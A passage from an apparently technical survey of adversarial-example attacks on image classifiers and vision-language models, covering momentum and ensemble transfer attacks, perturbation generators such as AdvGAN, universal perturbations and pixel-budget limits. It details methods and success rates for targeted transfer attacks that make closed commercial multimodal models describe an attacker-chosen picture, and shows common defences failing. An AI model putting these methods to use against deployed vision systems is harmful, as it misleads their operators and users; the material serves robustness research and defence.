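To find out which part of the process made the adversarial examples fail, the researchers applied simple transformations to 1,000 digital images with a perturbation size of 16/255. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative attacks. Some of the printed pictures also fooled a phone app that ran a different network, so they worked both through a camera and on a model they were not made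 for. The researchers demonstrated this but did not measure a success rate.

### Momentum

If repeated attacks transfer badly because they overfit, the remedy is to keep the repetition and make each step depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities. Dong and colleagues did this by adding momentum. Each step takes the sign of g, the running total of past gradients:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)‖₁

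xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

The total starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Setting μ = 0 gives BIM, while μ = 1, which worked best, counts all past gradients equally. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm gives them all the same overall size, so one large gradient can't outweigh the others.

Suppose the rescaled gradient for one pixel value is 5, then −2, then −1 over three steps, in some small unit. BIM moves the value up once and down twice, so it ends one step below the original. With momentum, the attack follows the running totals, which are 5, 3 and 2. These are all positive, so the value moves up three times. A weak reversal, which may reflect only a local bump in the surrogate's loss, doesn't change the direction.

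Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly. The table gives the share that each network misclassified after an attack on Inception v3. The attacks had a budget of 16/255, and the repeated methods took ten steps.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
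| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| BIM with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

FGSM beat BIM in ten of the twelve pairings of normally trained networks, so the pattern from 2016 usually held. Adding momentum to BIM roughly doubled its success on the other networks without reducing its success on the surrogate. Successive perturbations also pointed in more similar directions with momentum, which fits the overfitting explanation. But Dong and colleagues point out that steadier steps also make the perturbation longer, and their experiments do not separate the two effects.

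### Averaging over altered copies

A perturbation that works only when every pixel is in its exact place is unlikely to work on another network. The attacker can discourage such perturbations by computing the gradient on several altered copies of the image and averaging:

ḡ = (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓJ(θ, Tⱼ(xₖ), y)

Here T₁ to Tₘ are random or fixed transformations. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) lists several choices, including shifting the image, scaling its pixel values and mixing in a small portion of other images. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) collects gradients at several points along the direction of the previous gradient instead of transforming the image.

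Tao and colleagues compared four transformations in 2025, using a ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255. The table shows how often the altered images fooled Inception v3.

| Copies used for the gradient | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 36.8% |
| Shifted | 23.4% | 34.1% |
| Scaled pixel values | 29.6% | 52.6% |
| Resized and padded | 35.6% | 54.9% |
| Mixed with other images | 37.9% | 63.0% |

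Most of the transformations add to the effect of momentum, so the two remedies seem to address different parts of the problem. The exception is shifting, which did slightly worse when combined with momentum than momentum did alone.

### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can also compute the perturbation on several networks together. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' logits, with weights wₖ that add up to 1, and attacked the result as if it were a single network:

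z(x) = Σₖ wₖzₖ(x)

Averaging the probabilities or the losses also works, but averaging the logits produced images that transferred better in every test. The images were made by attacking three networks together, then tested on a fourth. When the fourth was Inception v3, the momentum attack fooled it on 87.9% of the images, compared with 53.6–69.8% when only one of the other three was attacked.

These tests also provide the best evidence for the overfitting account. With three surrogates, plain BIM transferred better than FGSM to all four held-out networks. On Inception v3, BIM's success rate was 72.1% and FGSM's was 45.7%. Iterating no longer hurt transfer once the attack had more than one network to fit. Dong and colleagues compare the surrogates to training data, since an attack that has to work on more of them generalises better to a new network.

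Adversarially trained networks were harder to fool. Dong and colleagues crafted adversarial images against six networks together and tested them on a seventh, which had been trained on adversarial images computed on other networks as well as on itself. Their momentum attack succeeded on 23–40% of the images, depending on which network they held out.

### The 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret photographs. An attack program had 500 seconds to alter each batch of 100 images, within a limit drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 grey levels. It could not query the defences. Its score was the share of image-defence pairings in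 which the defence gave a wrong answer.

Dong and colleagues' team won the 91-entry untargeted contest by taking ten momentum steps against the averaged logits of eight networks. They scored 78.2%, while the organisers' FGSM baseline scored 34.6%. The team also won the targeted contest with 40.2%, twice the score of a 20-step targeted version of BIM.

Both winners did much worse against their most difficult opponents than they did on average. The winning attack succeeded on only 13.6% of the images in its worst result, and no attack had a worst result better than 34.1%. The winning defence, also from Dong and colleagues' team, classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly on average but only 11.8% of those from its most difficult opponent. The defence with the best worst result, 53.6%, came 24th.

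The scores probably overstate success against truly unknown models, because entrants could build their defences on well-known public networks. The winning ensemble included the network behind the organisers' best baseline defence. In the targeted contest, the winners found no transfer in their tests, so they attacked several commonly used networks.

### Transfer between classifiers today

The newest attacks on classifiers still use momentum, but refine it. The table gives more of Tao and colleagues' results with the ResNet-34 surrogate and a budget of 8/255. NCS is a recent, more elaborate momentum attack, and AdaNCS adds Tao and colleagues' rescaling of each pixel value to it. The last column shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the altered pictures differ from the originals in the features a network extracts.

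| Attack | ResNet-34 (surrogate) | Inception v3 | Small vision transformer | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 99.6% | 20.7% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 10.1 |
| BIM | 99.6% | 20.6% | 8.6% | 8.8% | 11.7 |
| BIM with momentum | 100.0% | 36.8% | 17.4% | 15.1% | 30.3 |
| NCS | 100.0% | 62.8% | 35.6% | 34.9% | 60.7 |
| AdaNCS | 100.0% | 64.5% | 37.4% | 36.5% | 63.5 |

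AutoAttack transfers no better than BIM, so an attack's success with full access to a model is a poor predictor of its success without that access. Adversarial examples made on a convolutional network are also much harder to transfer to a vision transformer than to another convolutional network.

The attacks that transfer best also change the pictures most, though all of them stay within the same limit on how much each pixel can change. Part of their advantage may therefore come from using more of the change the limit allows. They also need more computation. A test run of NCS took 288 seconds, compared with 21 for plain momentum.

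Using three surrogates helped here too. AdaNCS then fooled the adversarially trained network on 67.5% of the images, and plain momentum on 31.7%.

### Models that take images and text

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. Its vision encoder first turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, which a language model uses to produce the answer. The encoder is differentiable, so an attacker with access to it can follow gradients back to the pixels as before. Success is harder to measure than with a classifier because there is no fixed list of labels.

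In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran white-box PGD on the open models LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision with 500 questions about photographs.

| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% |

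Fox and colleagues suggest that Llama is more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy falls less at large perturbation budgets. But at a budget of 8/255, Llama lost more accuracy than LLaVA did. Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% reported by its developer, Meta, a gap the researchers attribute mainly to their own set-up.

The attack also looks weak. LLaVA still answered two thirds of the questions correctly at 128/255, a budget large enough to turn every picture grey. Some questions can be guessed without the picture, but Llama's accuracy rose with the budget, which also suggests a weak attack. Fox and colleagues cite earlier work in which a budget of 1/255 was enough to control the captions of another open model, OpenFlamingo. Their own figures are therefore better read as upper limits on robustness.

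For closed models, the attacker has to rely on transfer. Fox and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which altered images succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard and 45% against OpenAI's GPT-4V. More recent attacks are targeted, and aim to make the model describe a different picture that the attacker has chosen. They use public vision encoders f₁ to f_M as surrogates and bring the features of the altered image close to those of the chosen picture x_t:

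minimise Σₘ D(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_t)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where D is a measure of the distance between features. The update is still a signed step, usually with the remedies developed for classifiers.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) took 300 momentum steps with a budget of 16/255 on three versions of CLIP, a public encoder trained to match pictures with captions. Before each step, they filtered the gradient to weaken patterns that vary from one pixel to the next, on the theory that these mostly reflect the surrogate's quirks. Across the 15 models they tested, their largest gain over the strongest earlier attack was 12.3 percentage points, on Claude Opus 4.6.

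Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive measurements in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They also took 300 steps at 16/255, but used five surrogates and averaged gradients over copies with altered brightness and colour balance. Each target model described the altered picture and the chosen picture in up to 25 words, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. The table gives success rates over 1,000 pairs of pictures.

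| Target | Strongest earlier attack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, average | 78.5% | 86.3% |
| Six closed models, average | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Chance resemblance between the two pictures cannot explain these rates, because one older attack in the same comparison succeeded on only about 0.1% of pairs. In 2017, the competition winners found no targeted transfer between classifiers, but producing one exact label out of 1,000 is harder than producing a description that shares the chosen picture's main subject.

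The open models' average may somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, since one surrogate was a small version of InternVL3 and the targets included two larger versions. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also finds direct transfer less effective against commercial models, and attributes this to the greater difference between surrogate and target.

Jia and colleagues also removed parts of their attack one at a time, testing on 100 pairs and the six closed models. Without the altered copies, the success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Giving all surrogates equal weight, instead of adjusting the weights during the attack, lowered the rate only to 80.0%. The complete attack scored about ten points higher on these 100 pairs than on all 1,000, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing with each other.

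Newer models can be easier or harder to fool than older ones. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both the picture and its caption, asked models whether the two matched, and found small versions of GPT-5 more robust than small versions of GPT-4.1. Because the attack also changed the text, the result does not show how robust the models are to changed pixels alone.

Simple image processing offers only partial protection. In Jia and colleagues' tests on the same 100 pairs, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%. The best of the six defences, a neural network trained to remove perturbations, reduced it only to 58.7%, even though the attack had not been adapted to any of the defences.

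## Neural networks that generate the perturbation

Gradient attacks compute the perturbation for each image from scratch. An attacker can instead train a second neural network, G, called a perturbation generator, to output perturbations that fool the target. Once G is trained, generating a perturbation for a new image takes only one forward pass through G.

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, proposed such generators as a faster alternative to gradient attacks, but training them still relies on the input gradient. The attacker freezes the target's weights θ, feeds it the altered image x + G(x), and backpropagates the loss through the target to the pixel values, then on into the generator's weights φ:

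∇_φ J = (∂G(x)/∂φ)ᵀ ∇ₓJ(θ, x + G(x), y)

The factor on the right is the input gradient at the altered image. PGD uses this gradient to change a single image, whereas training the generator uses it to update the weights that produce perturbations for all later images.

### The cost with training included

In *NODE-AdvGAN*, Xie, Wu and He (2024) timed several attacks on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. FGSM took 2.60 seconds to alter 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, ten-step BIM took 17.10 seconds, and AdvGAN, a generator from 2018, took 0.12 seconds.

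These times leave out the training. Xie and colleagues trained their generators for 150 passes over 50,000 images, which makes 7.5 million image presentations. Each presentation needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the target, as FGSM does, so FGSM's speed gives a rough minimum:

- training: 7,500,000 × 2.60 s / 10,000 = 1,950 s, or about 32 minutes
- time saved compared with ten-step BIM: 17.10 − 0.12 = 16.98 s per 10,000 images
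- break-even point: 1,950 / 16.98 × 10,000 ≈ 1.15 million images

Compared with FGSM, the generator saves only 2.48 seconds per 10,000 images and breaks even at about 7.9 million images, far more than the 60,000 in CIFAR-10. The true break-even points are probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the time for passes through the generator.

With shorter training, a generator needs fewer images before it takes less computation than attacking each image separately. Baluja and Fischer trained each of their ImageNet generators on 6,400 batches of 20 images, or 128,000 presentations. That takes about as many gradient computations on the target as ten-step attacks on 12,800 images. But each of these generators aims at a single wrong class, so an attacker who wanted to be able to target any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 1,000 generators. Generators therefore suit an attacker who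 has to alter many images, or who has no time to compute gradients because the input keeps changing, as in live video.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer call their generators adversarial transformation networks (ATNs). For a target class t, they train one to minimise

β · L₂(x′, x) + L₂(f(x′), r(f(x), t))

Here x′ is the generator's output, f gives the target model's class probabilities, and L₂ measures Euclidean distance. The first term keeps the picture close to the original, and β sets its weight. The second pulls the model's output towards r, a version of its original output in which the target class t ranks first. To build r, the method sets the probability of class t to 1.5 times the highest probability and rescales the list to add up to 1. If the model gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is the target, r is about 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The other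 two classes keep their order, so matching r should require less change to the rest of the picture. The method needs no true labels, because it computes r from the model's own output.

With β = 0.010, three generator designs for MNIST made the classifier output the chosen digit for 62–69% of images on average. Lowering β to 0.001 raised this to 89–96%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals. The loss does not limit the size of the change, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of attacks that have a fixed budget.

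The perturbations transferred poorly. One generator design succeeded on 82.5% of images against the network it was trained against, but on only 7.7–28.9% against four others. The rate was 15.7% against one of the four that differed from the target only in its starting weights. Training the generator against three networks at once raised its success from 15.7% to 34.7% on one of the two networks it was not trained against, and from 28.9% to 64.1% on the other.

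On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception-ResNet v2 with four target classes: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra. They compared generators that redraw the whole image with generators that only add a perturbation to it. The redrawing generators made the classifier predict the target class on 57–92% of images. The perturbation generators succeeded on 43–86% of images for three of the classes but on at most 0.2% for "volcano", even though the researchers had used that class to choose the training settings.

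The perturbation networks' output also depended little on their input. One network added nearly the same faint image of part of a soccer ball to every photograph, so it had in effect learned a single perturbation that works on many images.

### One perturbation for every image

Such a pattern is called a universal perturbation. The survey *Adversarial Examples* defines it as a vector v that satisfies two conditions:

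‖v‖_p ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the model's label for x, ξ is the budget, and δ is the share of images on which the attack may fail. The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. Once the attacker has v, they can attack a new image by adding v to it, without running a neural network.

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations in 2016 and built them without a generator. For each image in a set, their algorithm finds a small change that fools the model, adds it to the running total and scales the total back to the budget. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes later methods that need no training images. These methods look for a perturbation that strongly activates the model's hidden layers when it is the only input.

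Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators for both purposes. To make a universal perturbation, they feed the generator one fixed pattern of random noise, and to make a perturbation for a single image, they feed it that image. In both cases they multiply the output by

min(1, ε / ‖G‖_p)

so that it meets the budget. Scaling differs from the clipping that PGD uses. If three entries of the output are 20, 5 and −10 and the limit is 10 grey levels, scaling gives 10, 2.5 and −5, while clipping gives 10, 5 and −10. Scaling preserves the pattern, but a single large entry shrinks all the others.

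The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 10 grey levels. The earlier method's figure in the last row is for GoogLeNet, an older network in the Inception family.

| Target | Universal, Moosavi-Dezfooli's method | Universal, generator | One per image, generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.8% | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception v3 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 98.3% |

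A generator that takes the image as input should never do worse than a universal perturbation, because it could output that perturbation for every image. On VGG-16 it did worse by three percentage points, so training did not find the best generator. Under an ℓ2 limit, the generators did better than the earlier method on both VGG networks but worse on ResNet-152, where they reached 79.5% compared with 88.5%.

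A universal perturbation can also be designed to make a network give a label the attacker chooses. For ten randomly chosen target classes, one pattern per class made Inception v3 give the target label to 52.0% of images on average. Perturbations made separately for each image raised this to 89.1%. The targeted patterns contained shapes resembling the target class. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, car or pedestrian. With a limit of 10 grey levels, a single pattern made it assign the attacker's chosen label to 92.1% of the pixels.

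Other researchers built similar generators at about the same time. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) includes the perturbation's size in the training loss instead of relying only on scaling. A method by Konda Reddy Mopuri and colleagues also rewards diversity, so that different noise inputs give different universal perturbations. According to *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020), adversarial training is surprisingly effective against universal perturbations. An attacker has far less freedom when a perturbation has to work on every image than when it is made for a single image.

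### The parts of AdvGAN

A large share of later generators derive from AdvGAN. Xiao, Li and colleagues adapted it from generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018). A GAN trains a generator to produce images and a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish them from real ones. AdvGAN adds a third network, the target model, whose weights stay fixed. The generator takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is unaltered, and the target model classifies x + G(x).

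The generator minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_adv + αL_GAN + βL_hinge

With z for the target model's logits at x + G(x), t for the chosen wrong class and E for the average over images, they are

- attack: L_adv = E[ max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t, 0 ) ]
- realism: L_GAN = E[ ln D(x) ] + E[ ln(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]
- size: L_hinge = E[ max( 0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c ) ]

Without the attack term, the generator could satisfy the other two by outputting no perturbation at all. This term falls to zero as soon as class t has the highest logit, so the generator gains nothing by pushing further. The realism term discourages patterns that give an altered image away. The discriminator trains to raise L_GAN and the generator to lower it. (In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version of this term, which trains more stably.)

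The size term discourages the generator from fooling the classifier with large perturbations. This hinge penalty is zero until the perturbation's Euclidean length exceeds c, and then grows with the excess. With c = 1.5, the penalty is 0 for a perturbation of length 1.2 and 0.5 for one of length 2. Baluja and Fischer's distance term, by contrast, penalises even the smallest change. Because perturbations can still exceed c, Xiao and colleagues also held all their attacks to a per-pixel budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

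They tested the loss terms on MNIST by removing or replacing them. Attacks trained with the full loss succeeded on 98.3% of images. The rate fell to 91.1% without the realism term and to 86.2% when a plain length penalty replaced both the realism and hinge terms. The discriminator probably helps training in some way other than by demanding realism, since that demand should make the target harder to fool. Xie and colleagues later varied α and β on CIFAR-10 and found, as expected, that giving the attack term more weight raised the success rate but made the images less similar to the originals.

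### Attacking without the target's weights

Xiao and colleagues call their main setting "semi-whitebox", in which the attacker needs the target's weights to train the generator but not to use it afterwards. The generator therefore remains useful to an attacker who loses access to the weights after training it.

In that case, the attacker first trains a copy f of the target b, a technique known as distillation. The attacker sends b images from outside its training set, records the outputs, and trains f to match them by minimising the cross-entropy between f(x) and b(x). The attacker then trains the generator against f.

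A copy that imitates the target on ordinary images may still differ from it on adversarial ones. In "dynamic distillation", the attacker therefore trains the copy and the generator together, repeating two steps:

1. Update the generator and the discriminator against the current copy.
2. Send the target both the original images and the generator's latest altered ones, and update the copy to match its answers.

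The table compares the success rates of the two procedures. A, B and C are small MNIST networks, and the two ResNets classify CIFAR-10.

| Target | Copy trained beforehand | Copy trained with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Network C was the easiest to attack with a fixed copy, probably because the copy had the same architecture. The generator trains on one network and attacks another, so the method is a transfer attack with a surrogate fitted closely to its target, although Xiao and colleagues say that it does not depend on transferability. The better fit requires querying the target throughout training, which the target's owner could notice.

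### What the AdvGAN tests measured

AdvGAN, with access to the target's weights, succeeded on 97.9% of images against network C, 94.7% against ResNet-32 and 99.3% against Wide ResNet-34. These networks had no defences, and PGD also fools undefended networks on nearly every image.

The rates were much lower against defended networks. Xiao and colleagues made perturbations for undefended networks and applied them to adversarially trained versions of the same networks. AdvGAN succeeded on 5.6–18.7% of MNIST images and 13.9–29.5% of CIFAR-10 images. It did better than FGSM and an optimisation-based attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. The comparisons did not include PGD, BIM or the momentum attack, although all three already existed. The highest rate, 29.5%, was against a PGD-trained ResNet. Such networks often misclassify 10–20% of clean images, so some of those errors may have occurred without the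 attack.

In a table of results for Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST challenge, AdvGAN reduced the robust network's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD and 95.23% for FGSM. But this was a weak version of PGD, and with 50 restarts PGD had come within a percentage point of AdvGAN's result.

AdvGAN also led the black-box part of the challenge, where it left the network 92.76% accurate, so the network got only 7.24% of the altered digits wrong. *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly cites the 92.76% as an attack success rate.

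To test realism, Xiao and colleagues altered 100 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, which is about 2.5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Inception v3 gave all of them the chosen wrong label. Fifty online workers then saw pairs of original and altered pictures for two seconds each and chose the more realistic one. In 500 choices they picked the altered picture 49.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. However, the study included no other attack, and changes of two or three grey levels are hard to see whatever their pattern, so the result does not show that the discriminator made the pictures more realistic.

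### Starting from the target's own features

In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) had the generator produce the altered image from random noise and the output of the target's last convolutional layer, instead of from the original image. They reasoned that a network's internal features are more vulnerable to adversarial changes than the input pixels. The attack's success rate on undefended networks rose from 97.9% to 98.4% on MNIST, from 94.7% to 97.2% on ResNet-32 and from 99.3% to 99.92% on Wide ResNet-34.

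The reported gains against defended networks are larger, with one rate rising from 13.94% to 43.2%, but the comparison has two faults. First, AdvGAN's figures match those in the original paper, except that the labels for two of the three defences are swapped. Second, Mangla and colleagues' attack accepts any wrong label, while the original paper focused on the harder task of producing a chosen one.

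The design also has a practical drawback. The generator needs the target's features for every new image, so the attacker must keep most of the target's layers and loses AdvGAN's main advantage over gradient attacks.

### Improving transfer

Zhu and colleagues kept AdvGAN's structure and changed the gradient that trains the generator. They replace the input gradient in the chain rule with

g = −sign( (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(θ, xᵢ, y) )

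where x₁ to x_N are randomly altered copies of the adversarial image. To make each copy, they add noise, split the image into wave patterns of different frequencies, change the strength of each pattern at random and put the image back together. The minus sign is there because training lowers its loss, while the attack has to raise the classifier's. The signed gradient thus returns as a teaching signal, and averaging over altered copies is meant to improve transfer, as it does for gradient attacks.

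The table gives success rates for attacks made on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255. NAA is a gradient attack targeting the hidden units that matter most to the surrogate's output.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM with momentum | 100% | 41.9% | 32.8% | 39.7% | 8.2% |
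| NAA | 97.0% | 83.0% | 74.7% | 80.6% | 31.5% |
| AdvGAN | 54.7% | 36.5% | 48.6% | 15.8% | 26.9% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 95.9% | 90.9% | 88.1% | 75.1% | 69.9% |

GE-AdvGAN's most impressive result is its lead over NAA on the adversarially trained network. Its lead over AdvGAN is harder to interpret because the AdvGAN baseline was probably badly trained. That baseline fooled its own surrogate on only 54.7% of images, whereas Xiao and colleagues had reported 100% on the same kind of network with a much smaller perturbation budget and a chosen target label.

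Both generators also use most of the budget of 16 grey levels. The average change per pixel value was 15.2 levels for AdvGAN and 13.9 for GE-AdvGAN. Zhu and colleagues describe a set of 1,000 photographs but no separate training set, so the generator may have trained on the images used to test it.

The reported speed of 2,217.7 images per second, 300 times that of the momentum attack, excludes training time. With ten altered copies per image and 60 passes over the data, training takes 600 gradient computations for each training image.

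### A generator that works in steps

Xie and colleagues replaced AdvGAN's generator with a small network that alters the image gradually. It learns a function F that gives the rate of change of the image v at time t:

dv/dt = F(v, t), with v(0) = x

The attack solves this equation numerically in five short steps, each adding a small multiple of F to the image. The procedure resembles BIM but uses F instead of the signed gradient, so the attacker doesn't need the target model after training.

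They also trained a version, NODE-AdvGAN-T, with a budget of 10/255 but used it at 15/255. They suggest that a tight limit during training makes the generator learn patterns that matter to many networks. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 as the surrogate. They measured visibility in decibels, and the last column converts those values to an approximate root mean square change.

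| Attack | VGG-16 (surrogate) | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | Typical change, grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 90.5% | 32.8% | 27.6% | 7 |
| BIM with momentum | 81.9% | 57.7% | 52.0% | 12 |
| AdvGAN | 97.1% | 45.6% | 34.7% | 13 |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.5% | 45.6% | 40.6% | 11 |
| NODE-AdvGAN-T | 96.5% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 11 |

The stepwise generator makes the perturbation less visible than AdvGAN's, but most of the gain in transfer comes from using a smaller perturbation budget in training. When Xie and colleagues also reduced the budget for the original AdvGAN, its transfer improved too. They chose a budget of 10/255 by measuring transfer to three networks that also appear in their main tests, which an attacker without access to the target could not do. The same budget still raised transfer success on Fashion-MNIST by an average of 18 percentage points.

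The gradient baselines for NODE-AdvGAN look weak. In a test with chosen labels, BIM succeeded on only 14.5% of images, although it had full access to the target model and a perturbation budget of 15/255. At about the same budget, the iterative least-likely-class attack had fooled Inception v3 on nearly every image. NODE-AdvGAN's 96.9% in this test is therefore better compared with AdvGAN's 85.5% than with BIM's result. NODE-AdvGAN's five steps make it slower than AdvGAN, and it takes 1.08 seconds per 10,000 images.

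### Repeated passes through the generator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, took repetition further by feeding the altered image back into the generator. They found that doing this with AdvGAN makes the perturbation grow rapidly, because the generator treats each altered image as a new original. Their generator therefore receives both the current image and the original x₀:

xₖ = clip( xₖ₋₁ + G(xₖ₋₁, x₀) )

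Two extra loss terms penalise the size of each step and the total distance from x₀.

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks at similar measured amounts of change, rather than giving every attack the same maximum. This makes it less likely that an attack scores higher merely because it makes larger changes. The table shows average success on seven or eight other networks, three of them adversarially trained, at the largest amount of change tested.

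| Surrogate | AdvGAN | PAR-AdvGAN | Best gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 63.8% | 72.8% | 42.9% |
| Inception v4 | 49.4% | 63.7% | 51.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 73.7% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.3% | 63.8% | 48.4% |
| Vision transformer | 77.5% | 81.6% | 70.8% |

PAR-AdvGAN beats AdvGAN with four of the five surrogates but loses by more than 16 percentage points with Inception-ResNet v2. AdvGAN's results range from 17% to 78%, so the size of any improvement over it depends heavily on how well that AdvGAN trained. On Inception v3, PAR-AdvGAN produced 335.5 images per second, compared with 176.5 for FGSM and 42.7 for the momentum attack, again excluding training time.

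### The ideal attack as a function

Whether a generator could ever match an attack that optimises each image separately is partly a mathematical question. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, describe the strongest possible attack as a function that assigns each image and label the worst permitted perturbation:

λ(x, y) = the δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε that maximises J(θ, x + δ, y)

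For logistic regression with weights w, labels 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ limit, this function is FGSM:

λ(x, y) = ε · sign(0.5 − y) · sign(w)

The perturbation depends only on which of the two labels the image has, so the ideal generator for this model would store one universal perturbation per class.

For other models, the worst perturbation depends on the image. Haldar and Song study a continuous version of PGD, in which the image moves along the gradient without separate steps and each pixel value stops at the edge of the budget. They sort images by the loss peak these paths lead to. Within each resulting region, the perturbation changes smoothly with the image, but it can jump at the border between regions. Neural networks can approximate piecewise smooth functions of this kind, so a large enough generator could in principle come arbitrarily close to the ideal attack.

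The argument assumes that the model is smooth, which ReLU networks are not. It also shows only that a good generator exists, not that training will find it. Training fell short in Poursaeed and colleagues' experiment on VGG-16, where the generator did worse when it was given the image.

Haldar and Song also treat adversarial training as a game between a classifier and a generator, and derive bounds on how the classifier's loss under attack converges as the number of training images grows. Baluja and Fischer had suggested a practical version that trains several generators against a saved copy of the classifier, mixes their images into the classifier's training batches, and replaces any generator that stops fooling it. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that such schemes risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a classifier loses its resistance to old generators as it adapts to new ones. Using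 a generator also saves less computation in this setting, because the generator has to keep adapting to a classifier whose weights change at every step.

Even a perfect generator would stay within the budget, because Haldar and Song's ideal function returns the worst perturbation of permitted size. AdvGAN's discriminator can favour more natural-looking changes within that budget, but it cannot extend it. With a limit of eight grey levels per pixel value, no generator of this kind can repaint a red car blue or turn it to face the other way, although a person would still call the result a car.

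## What a limit on pixel change leaves out

No program can judge exactly whether a person would still give an altered picture its old label, so the ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel as a substitute. It forbids some harmless changes and permits some that alter what the picture shows.

Brightening a photograph by 10% of the pixel range is harmless, but it moves each value by about 25 grey levels, three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of eight. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change values along a sharp edge from black to white. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measured the pixel changes in two small photographs, of a dog and a horse, after slight shifts and rotations that fooled a classifier. In each, at least one value changed by more than 220 levels, and the Euclidean length of the change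 was at least 15.83, nine times the maximum possible under a limit of 8/255.

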